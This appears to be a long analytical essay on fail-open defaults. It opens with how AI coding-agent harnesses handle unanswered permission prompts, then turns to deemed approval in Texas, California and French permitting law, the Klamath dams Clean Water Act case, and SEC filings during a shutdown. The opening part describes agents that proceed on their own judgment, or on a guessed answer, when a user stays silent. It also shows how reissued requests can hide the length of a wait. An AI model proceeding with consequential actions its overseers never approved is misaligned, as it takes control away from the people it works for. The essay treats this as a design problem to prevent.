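| Claude Code 2.1.198 | A question | After 60 seconds, the agent uses its judgment |
| Claude Code since 2.1.200 | A question | It waits, unless the user has set a timer |
| Codex, July 2026 | A question with a timer | After 60 seconds, Codex selects an answer |
| Cursor, mid-2026 | A question | The agent continues, believing the user skipped it |
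| Cursor | A change of mode | After 15 seconds the request expires, and the agent may believe the user refused |
| Jules | A plan | Jules approves it on a timer |
| OpenClaw | A command, with no screen to ask on | OpenClaw blocks it |
| Anthropic's developer kit | A permission or a question | It waits without limit |
| Microsoft's sample | A simulated share purchase | After 25 seconds, the program refuses |

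### What to tell the agent

A model gets information about the user only through the harness. If the harness reports silence as a skip, the message implies that the user saw the question and was content to leave the choice to the model. Users in the Cursor thread *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions* call this a safety problem. They want a separate message that the prompt timed out without a response, so that the agent can stop and wait.

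A false "no" does less immediate damage, but it also misleads. Suppose the agent proposes to fix a bug by updating a library, and the request expires while the user is at lunch. If the harness reports a refusal, the agent may conclude that the user objects to the update and try a worse fix instead. The false refusal stays in the conversation, where it can influence the agent's later choices and make it harder to work out who authorised what.

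If the agent is told that nobody answered, it can ask again later, try another person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. The Microsoft sample's first denial message states whether the user refused or the program refused after five unanswered or invalid attempts. But when the program refuses the next request, the message states only that an earlier one was denied, so the model is no longer told that the cause was silence. OpenClaw tells the main agent that a denied command did not run, but it doesn't pass denials on to subagents, the helper agents that the main one starts, so a subagent could keep waiting for a result that will never come.

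An accurate message isn't enough to make it safe for an agent to continue without a reply. Claude Code's message in July correctly reported that there had been no response, but it also included an instruction to proceed. For the deployment question, a better message would be: "No answer after ten minutes. The deployment did not run. Continue with work that does not depend on it." The harness would also have to block the deployment, in case the model ignored or misunderstood the message.

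### What developers' guidance and EU law require

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, treats waiting as a real drawback. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid stopping, such as asking a question while carrying on with other work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It should be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. By this standard, an agent could choose a page layout while the user was away, but it should be much slower to choose production over staging. The guidance covers when to ask, but it doesn't set a time after which silence counts as an answer.

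The September 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, came closer to a rule for what happens when the user does not reply. It required the user and the agent to agree on what the agent could do on its own and when it had to pause for approval. Each agreement also needed a "shutdown timer", a limit on time or computing cost after which work had to stop unless somebody renewed the approval. Codex's question timer instead lets the agent continue with a guess when the user does not answer. The two timers are compatible if the agent's guesses stay within what the user has already allowed and the shutdown timer still applies to the whole job.

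Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Ordinary coding agents usually fall outside that category. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. All of this requires a person to act, and the Article has no general rule for what a system should do when that person doesn't respond. A provider could therefore in principle make the system either stop or continue by default, provided the oversight was still effective.

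Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces from a camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This is a fail-closed default, because the action stays blocked while a confirmation is missing. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

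Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers.

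## Building permits and licences granted by silence in Texas, California and France

Deemed approval is a fail-open default written into law. Texas applies it to plans for dividing land, California to housing and other development, and France to about a third of the procedures its central government runs. An authority that doesn't want to grant an application by accident can refuse it before the deadline or delay the start of the review period. Texas cities did both, and the state legislature rewrote the law twice in response.

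### When the clock starts and what silence grants

Suppose a landowner applies on 1 March to a town that has 30 days to decide. If the application is complete, the town must decide by 31 March. But if a drainage study is missing and the owner supplies it on 1 April, the deadline usually moves to 1 May. Pausing, restarting or delaying a deadline like this is called *clock-stopping*. It is often reasonable, since the town cannot check drainage without the study, but it also lets the authority influence whether the rule for silence ever applies.

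Sending the application to the wrong office can have the same effect. Portelli and Sueur (2015), in *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013*, a report to the French Senate, give the example of a licence to sell drinks. The prefect, the central government's local representative, has to approve the licence, so writing to the mayor does not start the waiting period.

When the authority misses its deadline, the applicant has permission but no written decision to prove it. In France, the applicant has to ask the authority for a certificate confirming the approval. A Texas city must, on request, certify that it failed to act in time. This certificate replaces the city's usual endorsement, but the owner still has to record the plan with the county clerk. Three years after the 2019 law took effect, the Texas legislator Ryan Guillen asked the state's attorney general whether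 clerks had to accept such a plan and whether the owner first needed a court order (House Committee on Resolutions Calendars, *Request for written opinion concerning HB 3167 by Oliverson (86th Legislature)*, 2022).

Silence can also grant something that the law forbids, since nobody may have checked the application. French authorities can withdraw an unlawful approval, including a silent one, within four months, or three for a building permit. An owner who starts building the day after the authority's deadline to reply therefore risks losing the permit. The Italian power to annul a silent approval creates a similar risk.

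### Austin's bulk refusals

A plat is a map that divides land into lots and streets, and in Texas an owner generally needs the city's approval before recording one. This approval doesn't replace a building permit, so a later check can stop an unsafe house. But a badly placed street may be hard to move by then.

Texas law treated a city's silence on a plat as approval well before 2019. The older statute, which Killen (2020) quotes in *Implications of New Subdivision Shot Clock Rules for Municipalities and Developers*, gave the city 30 days to act and did not require it to explain a refusal in any detail.

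The Austin Zoning & Platting Commission's *Agenda* (2018) for 6 November lists eight land-division applications in a row, all with the staff recommendation "Disapproval". They ranged from one lot to 296 and covered 748 in total. City of Austin records of another meeting, apparently from around the same time, list 16 items for "Consent Disapproval", which the commission could reject in one vote without discussing each. Records of a third meeting list 13 more.

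None of these lists gives a reason, but the November agenda suggests that staff had not finished reviewing the eight applications marked for disapproval. Seven of the eight have 2018 case numbers between 172 and 181, so they probably arrived at about the same time. Ten of the 11 land-division applications that staff recommended for approval have case numbers from 2017 or earlier. The agenda also names the employee responsible for each of those 11, but lists only the department for the eight.

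The state's 30-day limit is the most likely explanation, but it may not be the full one. Three of the eight were preliminary plans, and Killen writes that the limit covered only final plats at the time. Austin may have applied a similar limit of its own.

Other cities apparently did the same. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of the 2019 bill reports complaints that some authorities avoided the deadline by "simply denying the application with generic comments". A fail-open default encourages these self-protective refusals. The city spends part of a public meeting on them, although they contain little about the plans.

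### Texas makes refusal harder

House Bill 3167 took effect on 1 September 2019. Local home builders called it the "shot clock" bill because they wanted it to speed up reviews, according to Austin Monitor's *Shot clock bill resets development review time* (2019). The law kept the 30-day limit for plats and extended it to preliminary plats and several kinds of development plan.

HB 3167 mainly changed how cities refuse applications. Ramos and Killen (2020), in *HB 3167*, explain that a city must now give a written reason for each objection and cite the ordinance behind it. Once the applicant has answered the objections, the city has 15 days to respond. The House Research Organization's *HB 3167* adds that each reason must relate directly to a legal requirement.

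Under the current Texas statute, published in Counsel Stack's *Texas § 212.009* (2026), a plat is approved unless the city disapproves it within 30 days and follows the rules on giving reasons. A plat could therefore be approved even if the city promptly refused it, if the refusal contained only generic comments. This removes the easiest way around the deadline, because somebody has to read the application to write a proper refusal.

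It also made ordinary absences risky. Austin Monitor's *New rules put pressure on land use commissions* (2019) reported that if the city cancelled a meeting, every land-division application on the agenda would be approved automatically. Austin had called two commissions together to explain this, but the chair of one, the Planning Commission, cancelled because only six members came and it needed seven to hold a meeting.

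The same article reports that, because of the deadline, staff expected to email many recommendations to commissioners, sometimes on the day of the meeting, leaving commissioners less time to read them carefully. David King, a commissioner who liked to study the applications, saw this as a problem. Andrew Linseisen, a senior official in the city's development department, said the law was "definitely detrimental to transparency", since residents would also have less time to look at a plan and object.

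### Cities move the argument to completeness

Because cities could no longer refuse applications so easily, they had more reason to control when an application counted as filed. Linseisen told commissioners that Austin had been "pretty lenient" about missing material and would now be stricter. If a plan needed an exception from the city's code, staff would reject it at the completeness check and tell the developer to request a separate assessment.

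Ramos, from Fort Worth's city attorney's office, and Killen, a land-use lawyer, list other changes that cities made. Some required a meeting before the application, or approval of technical studies before the owner could submit the plat. Others accepted plats only on fixed dates. Some stopped taking applications until they had rewritten their ordinances. Small cities that paid outside firms for reviews had a different problem, because the firm could put the reviews in a queue that the city didn't control.

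Fixed filing dates can add a long wait before the deadline starts to run. If a city accepts plats only on the first Monday of each month, an owner who is ready the next day waits about four weeks before the 30 days begin. The owner may also get less help. City of Arlington's *Arlington to Implement Changes Driven by New State Laws* explains that developers could previously submit a plan at any time, get comments and resubmit it, often more than once. The city replaced this with limited filing windows and warned that the process would be less convenient. A local ordinance of August 2019, published by eCode360 (2019), makes any gap in the required material grounds for disapproval, unless the application follows an alternative procedure.

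Cities have a fair argument for strict completeness checks. The City of Houston's *House Bill 866* says that reviewing incomplete plats would leave planning commissioners without enough information, so they would have to disapprove or defer more plats. When silence counts as approval, a city that accepts an incomplete plat can't simply wait for the missing pages.

House Bill 866, which Houston was discussing, would have stopped cities from setting conditions before an owner filed a plat and from delaying the start of the review period. It passed the Texas House but not the Senate. The dispute had become bitter by the time Guillen wrote his letter, in which he accused cities of "willful disregard" because they applied the 2019 law only to the division of land and not to other development plans. The letter presents the developers' side, and Guillen sent a copy to the Texas Land Developers Association.

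### The 2023 amendments

Texas changed its rules on complete applications in 2023. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of House Bill 3699 notes that cities had no consistent rule for when an application was complete or when the 30 days began. Under the new law, cities had to publish by 1 January 2024 a list of everything they required, and could no longer demand a study that state law didn't explicitly allow. *H.B. No. 3699* also denies cities any authority over completeness that the statute doesn't explicitly give them.

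*Post Session Update*, an explainer for Texas cities, notes that the law still doesn't specify whether a city gets any time to check that an application is complete before the 30-day period starts. An owner can now argue that the period began the day the application arrived, even if the city took another week to confirm it was complete.

The explainer also suggests ways round the ban on unauthorised studies. A city that used to require a "Traffic Impact Analysis" could instead request data on the likely traffic, though according to the explainer this would be less clear and less efficient. The ban can therefore make the paperwork worse, because the city still needs to know about the traffic.

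The law also helped cities by exempting development plans other than plats from the deadline and clearly allowing cities to set filing dates. It also let cities authorise staff to decide any plat, whereas most decisions previously had to be made at a public meeting. Staff can then decide even if a commissioner is absent, but residents lose a chance to comment, and the explainer warns that individual employees may face angry landowners.

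The 2023 law also lets the owner and the city agree to repeated 30-day extensions if the owner requests them in writing. The 2019 law allowed only one. A city may not require an owner to waive the deadline, but the owner may have reason to extend it. If staff find a small drainage error on day 28, for example, the owner can request another 30 days or receive a formal disapproval, and most owners would presumably request the time. The extension then helps both sides, but if extensions become routine, the 30-day limit has little effect.

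The National Law Review describes a separate 2023 law, House Bill 14, as allowing a third party to carry out a review or inspection when a city or county doesn't respond in time, so somebody still reads the plan. The article doesn't address whether enough engineers would accept the work or what they would charge. A private reviewer who depends on developers for business would also have a reason to be lenient.

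The deadline is hardest for small towns to meet. In *H.B. No. 1322*, a bill for the 2025 session, Hopper proposed giving places with fewer than 10,000 people 90 days instead of 30.

### California's two silences

California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977 sets two deadlines after which an agency's silence can count in the applicant's favor. The agency has 30 days after receiving an application for a development permit to say whether the application is complete. If it says nothing, the application counts as complete. The agency must then decide by a second deadline, and if it misses that one, the permit can be deemed approved.

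An agency can gain time between the two deadlines in several ways. It can find the application incomplete, which starts a new 30-day check when the developer resubmits. For many larger projects, the second deadline doesn't start until the agency has finished its environmental review. The developer and the agency can also agree in writing to extend the second deadline once, by up to 90 days. The Act forbids agencies from requiring a developer to waive the time limits as part of an application, but a developer who expects a refusal on the last day will often agree to an extension, as in Texas.

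Deemed approval also used to require public notice, so that neighbours could object before a project was approved by default. The legislature removed this requirement in 2025. *Reducing Red Tape*, by the law firm Cox Castle, calls the notice process "cumbersome" and says its removal gives developers a usable remedy when an agency misses the deadline.

The change was part of Assembly Bill 130, which took effect on 30 June 2025. The bill also gave agencies 60 days to approve or disapprove projects that need only *ministerial* approval, where an official checks a plan against fixed rules and cannot refuse one that complies (Ashe, Brundy and colleagues, 2025). Deemed approval is easier to defend for these projects than for others, because a developer whose plan follows the rules gets only what the agency would have had to grant anyway. The remaining danger is that a plan could break the rules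 and still be approved without anyone reading it.

CEQA Developments' *State Budget Bill Includes Landmark CEQA and Housing Law Changes* (2025) reports that the bill also makes cities permanently keep a public list of the application materials they require for housing projects. Cities must decide whether a site is historic by the time they find the application complete, so they can't raise the question months later. The bill applies the Act's housing deadlines to the California Coastal Commission, which controls development along the shore.

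Projects that Assembly Bill 130 exempted from environmental review got a 30-day deadline. The legislature soon adjusted that deadline in Senate Bill 158, which is covered in Holland & Knight's *California's 2026 Housing Laws* (2025). CalMatters' *AB 1007* describes another bill, which proposed giving agencies that share responsibility for a project 45 days instead of 90.

On 10 October 2025, the state enacted another law, which covers state agencies. According to BillTrack50 (2025), a permit counts as approved if the agency misses its time limit, and an applicant can appeal if the agency finds the application incomplete. The appeal may matter more than the automatic approval, because without it a late agency can keep finding something missing, and the applicant has no quick way to get a second opinion.

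California also limits when an agency can raise new objections. For permits that come after the main planning approval, such as building permits, the agency has 15 business days to check that the application is complete. When the builder resubmits, the agency can't raise anything it left out of its first list of missing items, according to the firsttuesday Journal. This stops a reviewer from raising a new fault in each round, a tactic that matters more where each new application restarts the deadline. It also makes the first reading more important, because a reviewer who overlooks a missing fire plan can't request it later in the same check.

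### France's rule and its exceptions

From 1864, silence from the French administration generally meant that a request was refused. A law of 12 November 2013 reversed this, so that two months of silence would normally count as approval. The rule applied to the central government from November 2014, and to local authorities and social security bodies a year later.

Portelli and Sueur counted 3,600 central government procedures.

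| Effect of silence | Procedures |
|---|---|
| Approval after two months | 730 |
| Approval after a longer period | 470 |
| Refusal, on grounds set out in the law itself | 1,800 |
| Refusal, under exceptions the government chose to add | 600 |

Under France's 2013 law, silence counted as approval in 1,200 procedures, up from 400, and as refusal in 2,400. The original 400 already included many ordinary building permits.

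The law allows silence to count as a refusal where automatic approval would conflict with France's international commitments, national security, constitutional rights or public order. The government applied this exception to gunsmiths' licences and entry to sensitive defence zones. It also would not let someone gain refugee status just because an office was slow. Financial requests are also excluded, because a missed deadline could otherwise oblige the state to pay compensation.

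These exceptions fit the cost formula fairly well, since a wrong licence for a gunsmith can do far more harm than a late one. EU law is another reason for the environmental exceptions. In 2001 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Belgium for allowing silent permits under directives on waste, groundwater and environmental assessment. Those directives require an authority to examine each application, and silence is no evidence that it did. France still allows silent approval in at least one environmental case. Silence can renew the approval of a site that stores and cleans up scrapped vehicles, though only after more than two months.

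The other 600 exceptions are harder to justify. The law allows them because of the subject of the decision or for "good administration", a phrase Portelli called vague. They include registering a boat and adapting a course for a disabled student. A student who gets no answer about an adaptation must treat the silence as a refusal, though approval by default would be unlikely to endanger anybody. Portelli and Sueur recommended auditing each ministry to reduce the number of exceptions.

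They also found the system difficult for the public to follow. Silence counts as approval after two months if parents apply to move their child to another school in the middle of a course, and after three months if they want a school outside their catchment area. It counts as refusal after two months for a place in the classes that prepare students for France's elite colleges, and after eight months for a room in student housing. The exceptions were spread over 42 decrees. Senator Pierre-Yves Collombat said during the committee's debate that the reform had made things more complicated and missed its aim. But the government, answering Morel-A-L'Huissier in *Question écrite n° 88471*, called the reform a major change because citizens no longer bore the harmful effects of official silence.

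In France, a town hall has one month to tell someone applying for a building permit which documents are missing, and after that the file counts as complete. In a 2022 case involving the town of Saint-Herblain, France's highest administrative court ruled that a town doesn't delay the deadline for its decision by requesting a document the planning rules don't require. If the deadline passes while the town is waiting for that document, its silence may have granted the permit.

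Article 13(4) of the EU's 2006 Services Directive has a similar rule for businesses that need authorisation to provide a service. If the authority doesn't answer in time, the business is authorised, unless an overriding public interest, which can include the interests of third parties, justifies a different arrangement. This test looks stricter than France's "good administration" test. The time limit starts only when the authority has all the documents. The authority can extend it once for a complex case, but must explain why before it expires. The directive generally doesn't cover planning and building rules, so it seldom determines whether somebody may build a house.

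### Whether the threat makes authorities faster

Supporters of deemed approval argue that authorities decide sooner when silence has a consequence they dislike. Portelli and Sueur report this effect in France, where offices had to reply in time to avoid granting unsuitable or even unlawful requests. But Portelli and Sueur give no processing times and were writing only eight months after the rule took effect.

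The Texas cases show that the threat of automatic approval changes how cities behave, but owners don't always get approval sooner. Suppose a plat used to take 60 days from first submission to approval. Under a new deadline, the city spends 40 days checking that the application is complete and then approves it in 25. The city has met its 30-day limit, but the owner has waited five days longer than before. A useful before-and-after study would have to count from the first submission and include every refusal and every application the city sent back. The Austin agendas show how many plats were up for disapproval, but not how long the owners eventually waited.

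Such a study would also have to separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the default. The federal deadlines that Wu studied sped up rulemaking even though most had no automatic outcome. Some of the speed that supporters credit to deemed approval might therefore come from the deadline itself.

The threat of automatic approval also does little for an understaffed office, which can meet the deadline by refusing applications, as Austin seems to have done. A refusal that identifies the faults is still more useful to a developer than months of silence, because the developer can correct them. The Texas requirement to give specific reasons may well have helped applicants more than automatic approval did.

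## Water-quality certificates in the United States and the one-year limit

Texas landowners sometimes agree to extend a city's deadline because they expect a refusal otherwise. Power companies and states also extended deadlines by agreement, although Section 401 of the US Clean Water Act gives a state at most one year to act on a request for a water-quality certificate. The company withdrew its request before the year ended and filed it again, and the state counted a new year from that date. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that California and Oregon had lost their Section 401 authority over a group of dams by doing this.

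### How a state loses its say

A company needs federal permission, usually from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), to run a hydroelectric dam or build an interstate gas pipeline. If the project may discharge anything into federally regulated waters, Section 401 of the Clean Water Act requires a certificate from the state where the discharge begins. The state checks whether the discharge will meet water-quality requirements, then grants the certificate, with or without conditions, or refuses it. Any conditions become part of the federal licence, and a refusal blocks the licence. Some Native American tribes have the same power over waters on their reservations.

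The statute gives the state "a reasonable period of time (which shall not exceed one year)" to act (GovInfo). If the state "fails or refuses to act" in that time, the project no longer needs the certificate. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1971 regulations made six months the usual period. Under the 2023 regulations, the state and the federal agency can agree on any period up to a year (CustomsMobile, *Reasonable period of time*), and the federal agency determines whether the state has missed its deadline (J. J. Keller, 2024).

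This fail-open default removes only the need for the state's approval, since FERC must still decide whether to license the project. But FERC's review may be a poor substitute for the state's. Congress introduced the certificate because federal agencies had been licensing projects without any assurance that the projects would meet water-quality standards, according to an EPA proposal in the Federal Register (2026).

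### Restarting the year

Suppose a company requests a certificate on 1 March 2014, and by February 2015 the state still lacks a study of the river's fish. The state can refuse the request, let the deadline pass and lose its chance to decide, or suggest that the company withdraw the request. If the company withdraws it on 20 February 2015 and files the same request again that day, the state treats it as new and claims another year, until 20 February 2016. They can then repeat the process.

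Davis Wright Tremaine's *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019) calls this a "commonly used workaround". The state keeps its power without having to defend a refusal in court, and the company may still get a certificate.

### The Klamath dams

*Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, decided by the D.C. Circuit in 2019, concerned a series of hydroelectric dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon. The power company PacifiCorp ran them under a licence from 1954. In 2004 it applied for a new one, proposing to keep the upper dams and decommission the rest. It requested certificates from both states in 2006, the year the old licence expired. By 2019 neither state had decided, although PacifiCorp had met every other milestone for the new licence.

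In 2010, PacifiCorp and the states signed a settlement with tribes, farmers, conservation groups and others that aimed to decommission the dams by 2020. In the meantime, PacifiCorp would pay for some environmental measures, and the states would put their reviews on hold. The settlement required PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its requests "as necessary to avoid the certifications being deemed waived". Each year the company sent a one-page letter that withdrew the request and resubmitted it unchanged.

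The plan depended on federal money that never came, and in 2016 some parties signed an amended version. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, signed neither version. In May 2012 it had asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their power. FERC declined in 2014, and the tribe went to court.

The delay suited most of the parties that had agreed to it. PacifiCorp could keep running dams that fell short of modern environmental standards, and the court presumed that modernising them would have cost more than it was worth. The states and conservation groups preserved a dam-removal plan that an early decision on the licence might have disrupted. The Hoopa, who were not part of the agreement, had to live with the old dams.

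Another default let PacifiCorp keep operating on one-year interim licences after the old licence expired, so it lost little by waiting. If the dams had had to stop in 2006, PacifiCorp would have had a strong reason to press for a decision. The developer of a new pipeline does have such a reason, because it earns nothing until it can build.

### Why the court found a waiver

FERC argued that each resubmission was a separate request with its own year, so the states had never missed a deadline. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the time limit applies to a specific request, but found that PacifiCorp had made only one. The annual letters did not change the request, and the settlement showed that the company never meant to submit a new one. The court called the states' conduct "deliberate and contractual idleness" and held that it amounted to a failure and refusal to act.

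The judges also reasoned that if the practice were lawful, a state and an applicant could postpone a federal licence indefinitely, which Congress had written the limit to prevent. The states did not need time for missing information either, since PacifiCorp's request had been complete for more than a decade.

FERC objected that a waiver would force it to deny the licence, after which PacifiCorp would need a plan for decommissioning the dams. That plan, it said, would involve new discharges, which would require new state certificates and put the parties back where they started. The court replied that these practical concerns could not override the statute, and that a waiver would at least let the Hoopa and FERC back into the negotiations.

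The ruling left open how much a request must change before it counts as new. If a company withdrew its plans, redesigned a dam and filed again, the state might still get another year to decide.

The amended settlement eventually led to the removal of four dams, which FERC approved in 2022 and contractors completed in 2024. The delay therefore preserved a deal that many people on the river wanted, though the court thought decommissioning might have been well under way by 2019 if FERC had found a waiver when it first occurred.

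### Refusals in place of withdrawals

Environmental groups, supported by 21 states, asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, but the Court declined in December 2019, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Section 401 Water Quality Certification*. By then FERC had already applied the ruling to the Constitution Pipeline, a proposed gas pipeline into New York. New York had refused a certificate in 2016, after the company withdrew and resubmitted its request. FERC decided that the state had already waived its power when it refused the certificate, so the refusal no longer blocked the project.

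Other appeals courts then narrowed the effect of *Hoopa Valley*. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit rejected FERC's finding that North Carolina had waived its power over a small hydroelectric project, because the evidence did not show that the state and the applicant had coordinated the resubmission. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in 2022 about three projects in California, finding that the applicants had chosen to withdraw their requests rather than face a refusal and that the state had merely gone along.

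Under these decisions, a lot depends on whose idea the withdrawal was, although the licence is equally late either way. The distinction is also hard to apply, because an official can prompt a company to withdraw without asking it to, for example by writing, "We can't approve this by Friday."

States could also gain time more safely by refusing a certificate "without prejudice", which lets the applicant file again. California repeatedly refused two irrigation districts this way, and the districts argued that the state had only been stalling. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit held that a refusal within the year counts as acting, even if it does not settle whether the project meets water-quality standards. Nossaman's *EPA Proposes Limitations To States' Clean Water Act Section 401 Permitting Power* (2026) describes California as one of several states that have used both refusals without prejudice and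 resubmissions to extend their reviews.

Such a refusal may leave the applicant waiting as long as before. But it is a decision on the record that the applicant can challenge, whereas an agreed withdrawal leaves no decision to appeal.

### The rules of 2020, 2023 and 2026

The EPA has changed its regulations on resubmission three times since *Hoopa Valley*.

| EPA rule | May a state ask an applicant to withdraw and resubmit? | Who decides what a request must contain? |
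|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No | The EPA |
| 2023 | The rule does not forbid it | The EPA sets a minimum, and states can add to it |
| 2026, in force from 2 February 2027 | No | The EPA |

A federal judge in California struck down the 2020 rule in October 2021, but the Supreme Court reinstated it in April 2022 during the appeal. Eleven states sued over its 2023 replacement. The EPA announced the latest rule on 2 December 2026, and it is also likely to face lawsuits, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump Administration limits states’ authority to block pipeline construction* (2026).

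The year starts only when the state receives a complete request, and Texas cities and developers fought over this same point. EPA (2026) says a single checklist will tell every applicant what is needed to start the review. The new rule also limits the state's review to the discharge itself instead of the whole activity (ECOticias, *Some states and Tribes opposed it*, 2026). A narrower review should take less time, but the state may then be unable to address other damage to the river. The California State Water Resources Control Board (2026), one of the two reviewers in the Klamath case, opposed the proposal in February.

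The ban on asking for a resubmission may have less effect than it seems to. The EPA describes it as covering requests by states and tribes. An applicant who expects a refusal still has a reason to withdraw without being asked, and the Ninth Circuit did not treat such a withdrawal as a waiver. In its January proposal, the EPA also confirmed that a state may refuse a certificate if the applicant fails to supply information the state needs. States that can no longer ask for more time will probably refuse more certificates without prejudice.

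### Refiling a merger notice

US merger law allows a limited version of the same manoeuvre. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may complete the deal. An agency that has doubts can extend the wait by demanding many more documents, which often take the companies months to supply.

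To avoid that demand, the buyer can withdraw its notice near the end of the 30 days and refile it within two business days. The agency gets another 30 days, and the buyer pays no second filing fee. This can suit both sides if the agency has only a few questions left.

The merger rules allow this free refiling only once per deal, so it adds about a month, while PacifiCorp's letters added more than ten years. If the agencies stay silent by mistake, the error is also easier to correct, because they can still sue to undo a merger after the waiting period ends.

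### Why both sides may want more time

When a state can refuse instead of letting its deadline pass, an applicant may gain a lot by agreeing to wait. Suppose a pipeline certificate is worth $10 million to a company, and the state will refuse it on the last day rather than lose its say. With another year, there is a 60% chance that the state would approve it. If the extra year costs the company $1 million, agreeing to wait is worth

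0.6 × $10 million − $1 million = $5 million,

while insisting on the deadline gets it a refusal worth nothing. The company should agree to wait unless the year costs more than $6 million. For the owner of an existing dam that keeps earning money, the delay may cost nothing at all.

The calculation leaves out everyone else affected by the decision. The Hoopa had not signed the settlement, so they could not insist on the deadline in the negotiations, and going through FERC and the court took them more than six and a half years. If the reviewer and the applicant can agree to ignore a time limit, someone else needs a quick way to enforce it.

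An AI agent's approval gate could have the same problem if the reviewer has a "remind me later" button that cancels the request and submits it again. Each new request restarts the timeout, so the log may show that no request timed out even though the agent has been waiting for a week. The harness should keep the time of the first submission and carry it over to later copies. It would then need a rule for when a changed action counts as a new request, a question the D.C. Circuit left open.

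### What the case leaves unknown about ordinary requests

The Klamath dispute involved two states, an unusually large settlement and a contract that put the delay in writing. Most certificate applications involve none of these. Because the delay was deliberate, the case also can't show whether the one-year limit makes a state handle a routine request faster.

FERC's figures are more general but easy to misread. When the parties filed their briefs, 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state certificate, four of them for more than ten years. A count of pending cases overrepresents slow ones, because quick cases soon drop out of it. Suppose states receive 100 simple requests a year and decide each in three months, along with five difficult ones that each take ten years. On an average day, 25 simple requests and 50 difficult ones are pending, so difficult requests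 make up two thirds of the pending cases but less than 5% of those received.

Oil & Gas Watch cites a New York Times figure that states and tribes signed off on 95% of the permits that the Army Corps of Engineers approved, many of which are for filling wetlands or dredging. The figure doesn't show how often states refuse certificates, because the Corps can't approve a permit after a state has refused one. It also doesn't show how long the certificates took, or how many applicants withdrew and filed again before they got one.

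## Financial, energy and telecom filings that take effect without a decision

California and Oregon stayed silent on the Klamath dams because they had agreed to. Reviewers can also fail to answer because nobody is at work or because they disagree. A government shutdown left the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share sales, without most of its staff for 43 days from 1 October 2025, and some companies used a law that lets their filings take effect after 20 days. Tied votes also let filings take effect at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2006 and at FERC, the energy regulator, in 2021. All three agencies work under fail-open defaults, but the laws differ on who is accountable for the outcome.

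### Why companies give up automatic approval

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. Under section 8 of the Securities Act of 1933 (U.S. Code, *Commerce and Trade*), the statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, and the company can then sell the shares, unless the SEC sets an earlier date or intervenes.

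Companies normally give up this default by adding a "delaying amendment", a few lines at the bottom of the cover page. Under the SEC rule in LegalFix's *Delaying amendments*, such a filing counts as made on whatever later date is needed to keep it from taking effect. The 20 days never run out, so the company waits until the SEC approves the filing or the company itself restarts the deadline.

Companies wait partly because they fear a stop order, which suspends a registration. The law firm Davis Polk's client guide, *IPOs and other public offerings during the government shutdown* (2025), describes this fear among companies considering going ahead before the SEC finishes its review.

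Waiting also gives the company more control over timing. Once the review is over, it can ask the SEC to make the statement effective on a day when the market looks favourable. The automatic route is less flexible, because an amendment usually restarts the 20 days. SEC staff often send several rounds of comments, and each could lead to another amendment.

### The 2025 shutdown

During the shutdown, companies could still file, but no staff were available to review registration statements or declare them effective. A company with a delaying amendment had to wait indefinitely unless it removed the amendment and waited out the 20 days.

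The pricing rules made that difficult for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Companies like to set the final price at the last moment, after gauging demand. Read literally, the rule that lets them leave the price out of the filing applied only to statements that the SEC had "declared" effective. On 9 October the SEC's staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the price and used the automatic route, according to Goodwin's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Updates Guidance* (2025).

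Applicants had pressed for this change. Cooley's *How Navan's IPO Stayed the Course* (2025) says that Cooley, its client Navan and other law firms had told the SEC about the problems the shutdown was causing. Navan, which sells business-travel software, filed an amended statement on 10 October and had raised $923.1 million by the end of the month.

Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee (2025), in *Taking the Plunge*, counted 132 filings that chose the 20-day route between 1 October and 6 November.

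| Purpose of the filing | Number |
|---|---|
| Resale of shares by existing holders | 51 |
| Ordinary IPO | 30 |
| IPO of a shell company set up to buy a business | 20 |
| Further sale by a company already public | 10 |
| Direct listing, which puts existing shares on an exchange | 2 |
| Other | 19 |

These are filings, not completed sales. In late October, IFR's *US IPO market hacks the government shutdown* (2025) reported that eight companies were going public this way. Still, companies used the route far more than in the 2018–19 shutdown, when Wang and colleagues found only 23 such filings and knew of none that had taken effect. The new guidance on pricing probably explains part of the increase.

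Most companies nevertheless kept their delaying amendments and waited for the SEC to return. Letting a filing take effect automatically was of limited use because others also had to agree. Auditors had to consent to the use of their opinion in the filing. Nasdaq said it would consider a company with unresolved SEC comments only when the review was nearly finished and the company accepted the SEC's requests. Davis Polk knew of no team willing to launch an IPO with many comments outstanding or without SEC review.

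The IPOs that went ahead therefore tended to be ones the SEC had largely reviewed before it closed. In Carpenter and Grimmer's model of a regulator with a deadline, the cases still open at the deadline are the doubtful ones. But here the applicants chose whether the default would apply, and those with doubtful filings had good reasons to wait. The IPOs that went ahead were not necessarily safe investments. Wang and colleagues describe all but a few as modest offerings by very small companies, many in niche markets.

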